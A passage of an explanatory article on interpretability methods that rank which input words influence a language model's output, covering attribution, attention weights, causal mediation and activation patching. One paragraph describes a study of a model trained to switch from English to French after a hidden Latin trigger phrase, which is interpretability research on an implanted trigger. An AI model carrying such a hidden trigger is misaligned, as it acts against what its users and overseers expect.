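# Ranking the input words that influence a language model by activation patching across layers

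## What does it mean for a word to influence a language model's output?

A language model is a neural network that computes an output from text, such as a probability for every possible next word, or a label that marks a social media post as a true or false rumour. Some input words usually affect the output more than others. Researchers rank words by influence to find which ones led to a wrong answer, for example, or whether a model that screens job applications relies on the applicant's name. One way to rank them is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the network's internal state and measure how the output changes.

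### From words to an output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose one is continuing the sentence "Can you stop the dog from". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These six words are short and common, so assume each is one token. A token's position is its place in the input.

The embedding layer (layer 0) then looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Models like GPT-2 add a second vector that encodes the token's position; many newer models introduce position later. At this stage, no information has passed between words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit. Later layers mix in information from the neighbouring words, so the two vectors are very different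 by the end.

There may be 12 of those layers or more than 100. After each one the model holds one vector per position, the hidden state. Leaving aside some rescaling, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention brings in from other positions, and $f_i^{\ell}$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Information moves between positions only through attention. Each of a layer's attention heads computes a weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a "value" vector made from the hidden state at position $j$. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive,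 add up to one, and depend on how well a "query" vector from position $i$ matches a "key" vector from position $j$.

To predict the next token, the model uses the final hidden state at the last position, "from". It turns this state into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. So "dog" can make "barking" more likely only if attention carries information from the position of "dog" to the position of "from" in at least one layer.

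That describes a decoder, the type of model behind today's chatbots, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) removed this restriction with an encoder, a model in which every position draws on every other, to the left and right. BERT can classify a text but doesn't continue one. It puts a special marker token in front of the input, and a small extra layer converts that marker's final hidden state into label probabilities.

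Encoders are no longer the models that most people use, but they remain strong at labelling. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared encoders and decoders trained on the same data with the same recipe. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with one billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the decoder was better at generating text.

The two designs also differ in which hidden states a changed word can affect. In a decoder, replacing "dog" with another word leaves the hidden states at "Can", "you", "stop" and "the" unchanged in every layer. In an encoder, the replacement can change the hidden states at every position from layer 1 onwards.

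### Influence as a counterfactual

Did "dog" influence the prediction "barking"? This is a causal question, and the usual way to make it exact is to ask what the output would have been if the word had been different. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if it would have happened given the other and would not have happened without it. Later work replaced the yes or no with an amount, which for a word $w$ in an input $x$ can be written

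$$I(w) = s(x) - s(x_{w \to r})$$

where $r$ is whatever takes the word's place and $s$ is the number that someone reads off the output. Both are choices, and both change the answer.

A word's measured influence depends on what replaces it. Suppose the model gives "barking" a probability of 0.30 after a sentence containing "dog". The probability falls to 0.27 if "puppy" replaces "dog" and to 0.001 if "baby" does, so the influence of "dog" is either 0.03 or 0.299. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how much the model depended on that word rather than a near-synonym, while the second measures how much it mattered that the sentence was about a dog at all. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measures something closer to the first. It defines a token's sensitivity as the expected change in the output when the token changes slightly, divided by the size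 of the change. Other researchers delete the word or blank it out with an all-zero or average vector. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that such a vector can be unlike any real input, so the model may react to the unfamiliar input rather than to the missing word.

Which word counts as influential can also depend on the score, even when the model, sentence and prediction stay the same. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example using GPT-2. Methods that score the prediction "barking" by itself usually pick out the word just before it, here "from", because that word determines that a verb in "-ing" must follow. Yin and Neubig instead scored the gap between "barking" and a rival word. With "crying" as the rival, the influential word was "dog". With "walking" as the rival, it was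 "stop", presumably because one stops a dog from doing something unwelcome.

### Scoring every token, including the model's own

An input attribution method gives each input token a score for its importance to an output. *Week 7*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, describes the simplest method, which runs the model on the full text, then removes one token at a time and reruns it. Each token's score is how much the output's probability drops when that token is removed, so scoring six tokens takes seven runs. Gradient methods need less compute because they estimate how fast the output would change if each token's embedding shifted slightly.

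Scoring words one at a time can hide their joint effects. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", removing either one may leave the label "negative" unchanged, so each gets a score near zero even though the label depends on the pair.

Attribution is more complicated for generated text because a decoder appends each token it writes to the input before computing the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token in the context can receive a score for its influence on "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which does help to predict the next word. If the French words stay in the input but only the prompt can receive a score, the credit goes to "black".

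Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes an attribution should state five things: the score, what stays fixed, which output is being explained, how the model generates it, and which features can receive credit. The last item matters a good deal in practice. Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients on a path from an all-zero input to the real one, on a model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%, with most of the rest going to formatting tokens. These percentages describe influence on the next token, so they don't show that the question in the prompt hardly mattered.

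Giving credit only to the prompt's tokens also changed their order. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order, and nearly half of the top five changed. The choice between a token's logit, probability and log probability also changed the order, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. These figures come from short answers, one attribution method and mainly one model, so other setups may give quite different figures.

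The counterfactual also needs to be specified. Changing a word of the prompt and measuring how probable the original answer still is differs from changing the word and letting the model generate a new answer. A classifier that takes a post and returns a label avoids most of these complications, since it produces only one output and never receives its own output as input.

### Why not read importance off the attention weights?

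Attention weights seem to provide a ranking of the input words. The model already computes them, they are positive and sum to one, and they are easy to draw as a heat-map. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether they should be read that way, mainly using recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes a text word by word.

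*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared each word's attention weight with the effect of leaving that word out. The rank correlation was about 0.3 on film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 on a set of newsgroup posts. The paper also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction, and found them easily. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but another set highlighted "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that erasing the highest attention weight left the model's decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases.

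In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives one text at a time, which made alternatives easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to produce different weights, and the weights they got were less extreme. They also fed the original and alternative weights to a simpler model with no access to context. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 and the alternatives 0.700, but on one medical dataset the two did equally well. They concluded that attention offers one possible explanation of a model's output, but not the only one.

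This is a fair reply to the search for alternative weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and did not dispute them, and those are the results that matter for a counterfactual notion of influence. Jain and Wallace's data also suggest where the mismatch comes from. In a simpler network, where each hidden state depended on only one word, the correlation between attention and gradient scores on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Once hidden states mix information from several words, the weight on a position is no longer a weight on the word at that position.

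Transformers mix far more, and they can also put much of their attention on the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model goes to the marker that opens every text. One attention head in Gemma 7B shows how this can happen. It responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise puts its weight on the opening marker, whose value vector is tiny. Even a large weight on such a small vector adds almost nothing, so the head is effectively switched off.

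In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) multiplied each attention weight by the relative length of the value vector and by how closely its direction matched that of the layer's output. In four models of seven to eight billion parameters, they then blanked out the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much worse or better the models predicted text. Raw attention did worst of the four measures, even though the researchers had exempted tokens like the opening marker from removal.

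Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24% and saw no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a small Llama model. This evidence is weakened because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places apart but tested the models' behaviour at distances of 40 to 90.

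*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that there is no obvious reason to use attention to score input tokens by their responsibility for a prediction, since other methods are designed for that purpose.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The two sides disagreed about whether attention weights are faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A ranking of words is faithful if the top words are the ones the model relied on, and plausible if they are the ones a person would have picked.

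In an invented example, a classifier learns to label film reviews from a collection in which most of the negative ones happen to end with the words "Read more", left over from a website. Given "A dull, lifeless film. Read more", it returns "negative" with a probability of 0.95. Deleting "dull" and "lifeless" lowers the probability only to 0.94, but deleting "Read more" instead lowers it to 0.35. A ranking with "dull" and "lifeless" at the top is therefore plausible but unfaithful. Most people would take the faithful ranking, which starts with "Read" and "more", for a bug in the ranking method, but it's the only one of the two that would help anybody repair the classifier.

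Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. They also rule out human judgment as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings wouldn't need the explanation. Agreement with human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label, is therefore evidence only of plausibility.

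They also don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. A method might be good enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but fail at question answering.

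## How does replacing a hidden state measure a word's effect?

Changing a word and rerunning the model shows whether the word affects the output, but not how. The word's information can pass through many positions and layers, and activation patching measures these routes one at a time. Its definitions come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies causes acting through an intermediate variable, or mediator.

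### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain direct and indirect effects with a drug trial. The drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Comparing patients who get the drug with patients who don't measures only the total of the two effects.

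To measure the direct effect, doctors could give the drug and stop patients from taking any extra aspirin. The indirect effect is harder to measure, because doctors can't switch off the drug's direct action by holding something else constant. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) solves this with a counterfactual in which each patient goes without the drug but takes the aspirin they would have taken with it. In a real trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Researchers can easily make this comparison in a neural network by running the same sentence repeatedly and copying any internal value from one run into another.

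Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with making this kind of causal analysis popular in research on language models. The case study was gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Writing $y$ for the ratio, the total effect is its proportional change:

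$$TE = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

(The figure is sensitive to rounding. Working directly from the four percentages gives 93.8.)

Vig and colleagues then picked a mediator $z$ inside the network. It could be a single neuron, which here means one of the numbers in the hidden state at the position of "nurse". For the direct effect, the model reads "man" but the neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse". For the indirect effect, the model reads "nurse" but the neuron gets the value it would have had for "man":

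$$NDE = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 \qquad\quad NIE = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

The N stands for "natural", because the neuron always takes a value it has on one of the two sentences. In an invented example, changing the neuron alone raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, and changing everything except the neuron raises it to 12.6. The indirect effect is then 0.5 and the direct effect is 89. They add up to 89.5, less than the total effect of 92.6, because this neuron makes more difference when the rest of the network is processing "man".

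The two effects would add up exactly in a linear model, but they don't have to in a transformer. Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for attention heads, though not for single neurons. In the small version of GPT-2, the indirect effects of individual neurons summed to 4.0, while replacing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. An indirect effect is therefore not a share of a fixed total, and there's no reason to expect the scores of individual words to add up either.

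### Causal tracing

Vig and colleagues always patched at the profession word, so they could compare neurons but not words. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used whole hidden states as mediators and tested them at every position and layer. They wanted to find out where GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 48 layers, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

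1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it stands. The researchers store every hidden state and the probability of the right answer, $P[o]$.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The rest of the computation goes on as usual, but the model has lost much of the information about the subject, and the probability falls to $P_*[o]$.
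3. In the patched run, they start from the same noisy embeddings. When the model reaches layer $\ell$, they overwrite the hidden state at position $i$ with its stored clean copy, and the model computes everything after that from the mixture.

The total effect is what the noise costs, and the indirect effect of the state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ is what restoring it wins back:

$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\quad IE(i,\ell) = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

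These are plain differences in probability rather than proportional changes, so the numbers are not comparable with those for the nurse.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one, so the total effect was 0.922. The tokenizer had cut the prompt into nine tokens, with "Needle" split into "Need" and "le", and the noise went on the first four. Now suppose that restoring the hidden state at "le" after layer 10 raises the probability to 0.401. This value is invented, but the calculation is the real one:

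$$IE(4, 10) = 0.401 - 0.001 = 0.400$$

Hase and colleagues also divide by the total effect, which puts most results on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recovery). Here that gives 0.400/0.922, or 0.43.

Repeating the third run for each combination of position and layer fills a grid, with one run per cell. GPT-J, the model that Hase and colleagues mainly studied, has 28 layers, so this prompt would give 9 × 28 = 252 cells, or 261 with the embedding layer. Because the noise is random, Meng and colleagues repeated the process ten times for each text.

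A cell can represent more than one replacement. In their grid for this prompt, Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward networks at a time instead of a single hidden state.

Meng and colleagues averaged their grids over 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a hidden state raised that probability most in the middle layers at the subject's last token and in the late layers at the end of the prompt.

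To rank the input tokens, one picks a layer and sorts its cells from highest to lowest. If the cells at layer 10 are 0.400 for "le", 0.050 for "of", 0.020 for "Space" and lower for the others, those three tokens rank first, second and third. "Of" ranks second even though it received no noise, because by layer 10 attention has carried information about the tower to that position, and the clean copy of the state restores this information.

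You can also corrupt the input by swapping in a different name instead of adding noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the same three runs with the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower.

### Sufficient or necessary?

Meng and colleagues copied clean states into a corrupted run. One can also do the reverse and copy corrupted states into a clean run, which is closer to what Vig and colleagues did when they put values from the "man" sentence into the "nurse" sentence. With $s$ for whatever score is read off the output, the two measurements are:

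$$S(i,\ell) = s(\text{corrupted run with clean } h_i^{\ell}) - s(\text{corrupted run})$$

$$N(i,\ell) = s(\text{clean run}) - s(\text{clean run with corrupted } h_i^{\ell})$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first procedure denoising and the second noising, even when no noise is involved. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* gives the same pair of definitions for medical data, one for the mediator's effect in people without the exposure and one for its effect in people with it.

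The choice can turn a word ranking upside down. Take an invented review, "The plot is awful, the acting is terrible and the ending is slow", and a corrupted version in which "simple", "typical" and "short" replace the three adjectives. A classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the original and 0.10 for the corrupted version. Patching each adjective at the embedding layer gives these results:

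| Word | Probability if only this word is clean | Sufficiency score | Probability if only this word is corrupted | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| terrible | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

"Slow" ranks last by sufficiency because it contributes only a little, but first by necessity because no other word makes up for its loss. "Awful" and "terrible" score low on necessity because each makes up for the loss of the other. The same thing happens when words are removed one at a time, which is also a necessity test.

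The example needs "slow" because with only two altered words, sufficiency and necessity can't rank the words differently at the embedding layer. If a text differs from its corrupted version only in words A and B, corrupting A in the clean text gives the same input as restoring B in the corrupted text. So $N(A) = TE - S(B)$ and $N(B) = TE - S(A)$, and the word with the higher sufficiency score also has the higher necessity score. A word's two scores can still differ greatly in size.

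Sufficiency tests also miss words that only work together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" only if both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring either word alone has no effect, but corrupting either one in the clean prompt prevents the prediction.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda considers evidence that a state is sufficient for an answer much stronger than evidence that it merely matters, though he thinks both are informative. A model's answer can break for many uninteresting reasons, but a single state that switches the answer from wrong to right very probably carries the information that separates the two prompts. Necessity tests can also underestimate the importance of an attention head, because in some models later heads partly take over its job when it stops working.

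Which direction is better for ranking words depends on the question. The necessity score tests whether the label would have changed without a particular word, while the sufficiency score identifies words that could produce the label more or less by themselves. If the two rankings differ, that's a sign that the words interact, which neither ranking shows on its own.

### Patching layer 0 is the same as replacing the word

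At the embedding layer, activation patching gives exactly the same result as changing the text. To see why, write the first hidden state at position $i$ as

$$h_i^{0}(x) = e(x_i) + p_i$$

where $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of the token and $p_i$ is the vector for its position, if the model adds one at this stage. No other token appears in the formula.

Take a clean text $x$ and a corrupted text $x'$ with the same number of tokens. Run the model on $x'$, but replace the layer-0 state at position $i$ with the one from $x$. Layer 1 then receives

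$$e(x'_1) + p_1,\ \ \ldots,\ \ e(x_i) + p_i,\ \ \ldots,\ \ e(x'_n) + p_n$$

The model would have produced this same list of vectors from the corrupted text with the original word put back at position $i$. Everything the model computes afterwards depends only on this list, so the output must be the same.

In the other direction, copying a corrupted layer-0 state into the clean run is the same as replacing one word of the original text. The necessity score at layer 0 is therefore the counterfactual influence $I(w) = s(x) - s(x_{w \to r})$, with the corrupted word as the replacement $r$. A word with several tokens requires patching all of its positions together. The argument also applies when the corruption is noise. Restoring "Space" at layer 0 gives the same output as adding noise to only the other three subject tokens.

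So one can get the same ranking as patching at layer 0 by editing the text, without access to the model's hidden states. The layer-0 ranking is still useful as a baseline for later layers and as a check on the code. If patching at layer 0 and editing the text give different outputs, beyond tiny numerical differences, the code has a bug.

A patch can be just as uninformative when it covers many layers. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three language models prompts with sentences labelled "foo" or "bar", then swapped the two labels throughout. At the label positions, they copied the attention keys and values from the swapped prompt into the original run. Doing this at every layer reproduced the effect of the swap exactly in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, both the swap and the patch changed the gap in log probability between the right label and the wrong one by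 7.18.

Gao and Gao prove that this result had to happen, so it isn't strong evidence that these positions carry the labels. Before layer 1, every position outside the labels has the same state in both prompts. Suppose this still holds on entering some later layer. Attention at such a position then combines its own query, which is the same in both prompts, with keys and values that are either already the same or copied from the swapped prompt. Its output therefore matches the output for the swapped prompt, and so does the next hidden state. By induction, this holds through every layer to the final prediction. The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it also applies to a network with random weights.

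The result becomes informative once the patch is limited to some of the layers, because it then depends on where the model uses the labels and can't be derived in advance. In SmolLM3, another of the three models, copying the keys and values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 alone moved the gap by 2.94, compared with 5.55 for the full swap.

From layer 1 onwards, the hidden state at position $i$ contains information from other words, and patching that state alone into another run creates a combination that, in general, no text would produce. In the first layer of the "Nobel Peace" circuit, for example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together by predicting "Prize". At layer 0, restoring the state at "Peace" in a run on random words has no effect, because "Nobel" is still missing. After layer 1, restoring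 the state at the same position brings the prediction back completely, because that state contains both words. Restoring the state at "Nobel" has no effect at either layer.

Ranking the words by their scores after layer 1 would therefore put "Peace" first and give "Nobel" no credit, although the prediction depends on both. A patching score always belongs to a position, and layer 0 is the only layer where one can safely treat it as the score of the word at that position.

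### Where the effect has to be zero

At layer 0, the grid is zero at every position whose token is the same in both texts, whatever the model has learned, because the patch replaces a vector with an identical copy. If the texts differ in just one word, that word gets the entire total effect at layer 0.

In a decoder, the zeros continue through the higher layers at every position before the first altered word, because the states there are identical in the clean and corrupted runs. In an encoder, these zeros can disappear starting at layer 1.

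A word with these zeros can still be important, because patching only detects what carries the difference between the prompts. Nanda compares the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary", with a version that changes the second "John" to "Mary", making "John" the right answer. The two names in the first half of the sentence are the same in both prompts and come before the altered word, so both score exactly zero in every layer. Without them, though, the model would have no information about who was at the store.

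Researchers have to alter every word in a text to rank them all, because patching can't fairly measure the effect of a word that stays the same in every run. They can alter all the words in a single corrupted run or make a separate corrupted run for each word.

The other end of the network has forced values too. A decoder predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position, so restoring that state restores the clean output completely, and restoring any other state after the last layer does nothing. For a decoder and a single altered word that isn't the last one, this leaves the following possibilities:

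| Layer | Positions before the altered word | The altered word | Positions between it and the last | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer (0) | 0 | total effect | 0 | 0 |
| Layers in between | 0 | depends on the model | depends on the model | depends on the model |
| Final layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | total effect |

In Nanda's example, a ranking taken after the final layer would put "to" first and give every other word a score of zero. The ranking would be the same for a model with random weights.

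## Which replacement and which output score should be used?

Any ranking of words by patching depends on what replaces each word and on which number the researchers read off the output.

### Zeros, masks, noise and other words

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and someone wants to know how much "Colosseum" matters. They could overwrite its vector with zeros to test how the model does without anything at that position. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average vector over a dataset slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. But the state at "Colosseum" carries several pieces of information, such as that the text is in English and that it concerns a landmark, and either replacement removes them all. The output may then change for reasons that have little to do with Rome. Both replacements can also be unlike any real input.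 *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that grade answers, singles out zeros for this problem.

A mask token is a marker that stands for a hidden word. It is an ordinary input for BERT, which learned by guessing masked words, and for masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in masks over several steps. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe how their training hides anywhere from none to all of the tokens in a text. Most decoders have no mask token, though, and a BERT classifier fine-tuned on complete posts may not have seen one since its original training. Masking also measures only what a word adds to what the model can infer from the context. In "The dog barked at the postman", a model can probably guess a masked "barked", so the word may get a low score even if the output depends heavily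 on the barking.

Gaussian noise, the replacement used in causal tracing, tests how the model does with a degraded version of the word. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still complete the prompt correctly. With more noise, the embeddings stop resembling those of any word. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) keeps the noise small for this reason. For each token, it finds the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to one token at a time and ranks the tokens by how far the probability of the prediction falls. This measures sensitivity to a small disturbance, which isn't quite the same as what the word contributed.

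The last option is to swap in another word that makes a valid sentence, such as "Louvre" for "Colosseum". This tests the effect of having one word rather than the other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" before "is the leader of". Patching then misses any part of the model that only represents that the answer must be a country.

A swap keeps the input closest to the texts the model was trained on, provided the new sentence is valid. Random substitutes can produce nonsense, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues warn that changing tokens can destabilise a model just as changing embeddings can. The new word also needs the same number of tokens as the old one, or the positions no longer line up. "Louvre" is an obvious replacement for "Colosseum", but it's much less clear what should replace "of" or "not".

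### How much the replacement changes the result

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps on five tasks. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about a temple in Kyoto. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward networks at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With swaps, the peak hardly stood out and was two to five times lower, depending on how many layers they restored.

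This doesn't show which peak is right. Noise doesn't always give the bigger peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swaps gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, and on multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same peaks.

The model's internal behavior provides better evidence against noise. In prompts like Nanda's about John and Mary at the store, a few attention heads in GPT-2 small copy a name to the output. Over 500 such prompts, these heads put on average 0.58 of their attention on the right name. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the heads behave the same way with the names reversed. But if noise replaces it, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21).

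So noise had both removed the information about who was giving the bag and disrupted the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda then restored the output of the earlier heads that steer the name-copying heads. This recovered the whole effect after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 after noise.

The results also depended on which words they changed. They missed most of the name-copying heads when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every combination of replacement and output score when they changed the two names in the first clause.

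Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps, with noise only where no matching word exists. Their largest model had six billion parameters, and they only copied clean states into corrupted runs. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in a model with eight billion parameters. Its developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the phrase with either noise or random common words like "the" and "of", then restored the state at the last position.

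In 6 of 10 test cases, noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other junk instead of English. Recoveries with noise and with common words were still within about three percentage points of each other at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. The proposed explanation is that the attention heads in the next few layers combine the restored state with the states at the other trigger positions, which noise had corrupted.

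Kulumba and colleagues conclude that noise inflates estimates in early layers, but their figures show the opposite at layer 3. The comparison does support the claim that the choice of replacement can matter most in the early layers. This complicates word rankings, because a position still contains the most information about its own word in those layers.

### Does patching find the right words more often than SHAP?

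Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used patching to check whether the explanation a model writes for its answer matches how it reached that answer. They tested Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and a chat version. One of their three tasks, ComVE, consists of pairs of statements, one of which defies common sense. The model read the illogical statement and had to confirm that it was illogical. They used the logical statement as the corrupted input.

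They first compared noise with swaps on the smallest chat model. Noise left the two possible answers about equally likely, while swapping in the words of the logical statement reversed which answer was more likely. With only two answers, equal probabilities suggest that the model could no longer do the task.

Yeo and colleagues therefore used swaps. They arranged the indirect effects on the answer in a matrix $C_a$, with one entry per layer for each position from the first changed word onwards. They built a second matrix $C_e$ for the explanation, averaging over its tokens, and compared the two by their cosine similarity:

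$$\text{CaF} = \frac{\sum_{i,\ell} C_a(i,\ell)\, C_e(i,\ell)}{\lVert C_a \rVert\, \lVert C_e \rVert}$$

The Causal Faithfulness score is 1 if the same states matter in the same proportions for the answer and the explanation, regardless of how large the effects are. On ComVE, the chat models scored 0.44, 0.40 and 0.51 from smallest to largest, and the pretrained models scored −0.06, 0.24 and 0.39. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The matrices for the answer and the explanation come from the same pair of statements, so at layer 0 both are zero everywhere except at the changed words. That could make them somewhat similar even if the explanation had little to do with the answer.

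To justify patching, Yeo and colleagues compared it with SHAP, an attribution method that adds a word to many different subsets of the other words and averages the change in the output. Many of these subsets don't resemble real text. They counted how often each method gave the changed words a higher average score than the rest. Patching did so in nearly 95% of cases. For SHAP they report 12% for the logical statement and 50% for both statements. SHAP can't have done so for both statements more often than for the logical one, so the 12% presumably covers cases where it did so for the logical statement only.

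The 95% is much less impressive than it sounds, because only those words differed between the runs, so all the others score zero at layer 0. In later layers the effect can move elsewhere, but it has to move very early to change the average. Take a model with 26 layers and a statement with one changed word and 20 unchanged positions after it. Suppose that restoring the changed word recovers the full effect in the first $k$ layers, and restoring the last position recovers it in all the others. As shares of the total effect, the average scores over all layers are

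$$\text{changed word: } \frac{k}{26} \qquad\qquad \text{unchanged positions: } \frac{26-k}{26 \times 20}$$

The changed word has the higher average whenever $21k > 26$, so for any $k \geq 2$. Patching would therefore pass the test even if the changed word lost all its effect after two of the 26 layers.

SHAP can give credit to any word. For example, the logical version of the invented statement "He poured the milk into the lamp" replaces "lamp" with "glass". The lamp is absurd only as a place to pour milk, so removing "milk" or "poured" might well change the model's judgment. Patching can't give either word any credit at layer 0, because both words are the same in the two versions.

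Yeo and colleagues accept that changed words needn't always score highest, but they call SHAP inconsistent because it can rank the changed words highest for the illogical statement but not for the logical one. That difference could be correct, since "lamp" makes the illogical statement absurd, while no particular word makes the logical one sensible.

Their objection to SHAP's unnatural inputs is still valid, but the 95% barely strengthens it. A fairer comparison would also swap the other words, one at a time, and check whether patching still ranks "lamp" first. They do list as a limitation that patching mainly gives information from the corrupted words onwards.

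### Four scores for the same output

Let $r$ be the answer of interest ("Rome") and $r'$ a rival ("Paris"), with logits $z_r$ and $z_{r'}$. The simplest score is the probability $P(r)$, and the second is its logarithm. The third is the logit difference, which equals the difference in log probability because the softmax function divides both probabilities by the same number:

$$LD = z_r - z_{r'} = \log P(r) - \log P(r')$$

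The fourth, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, so here a word's effect is how much restoring it lowers the divergence.

These scores can disagree about which word matters more. Let the clean text be "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the corrupted text "The Louvre is in the middle of". The researcher restores one of the two changed words at the embedding layer and gets these invented probabilities:

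| | Clean run | Corrupted run | "Colosseum" restored | "city" restored |
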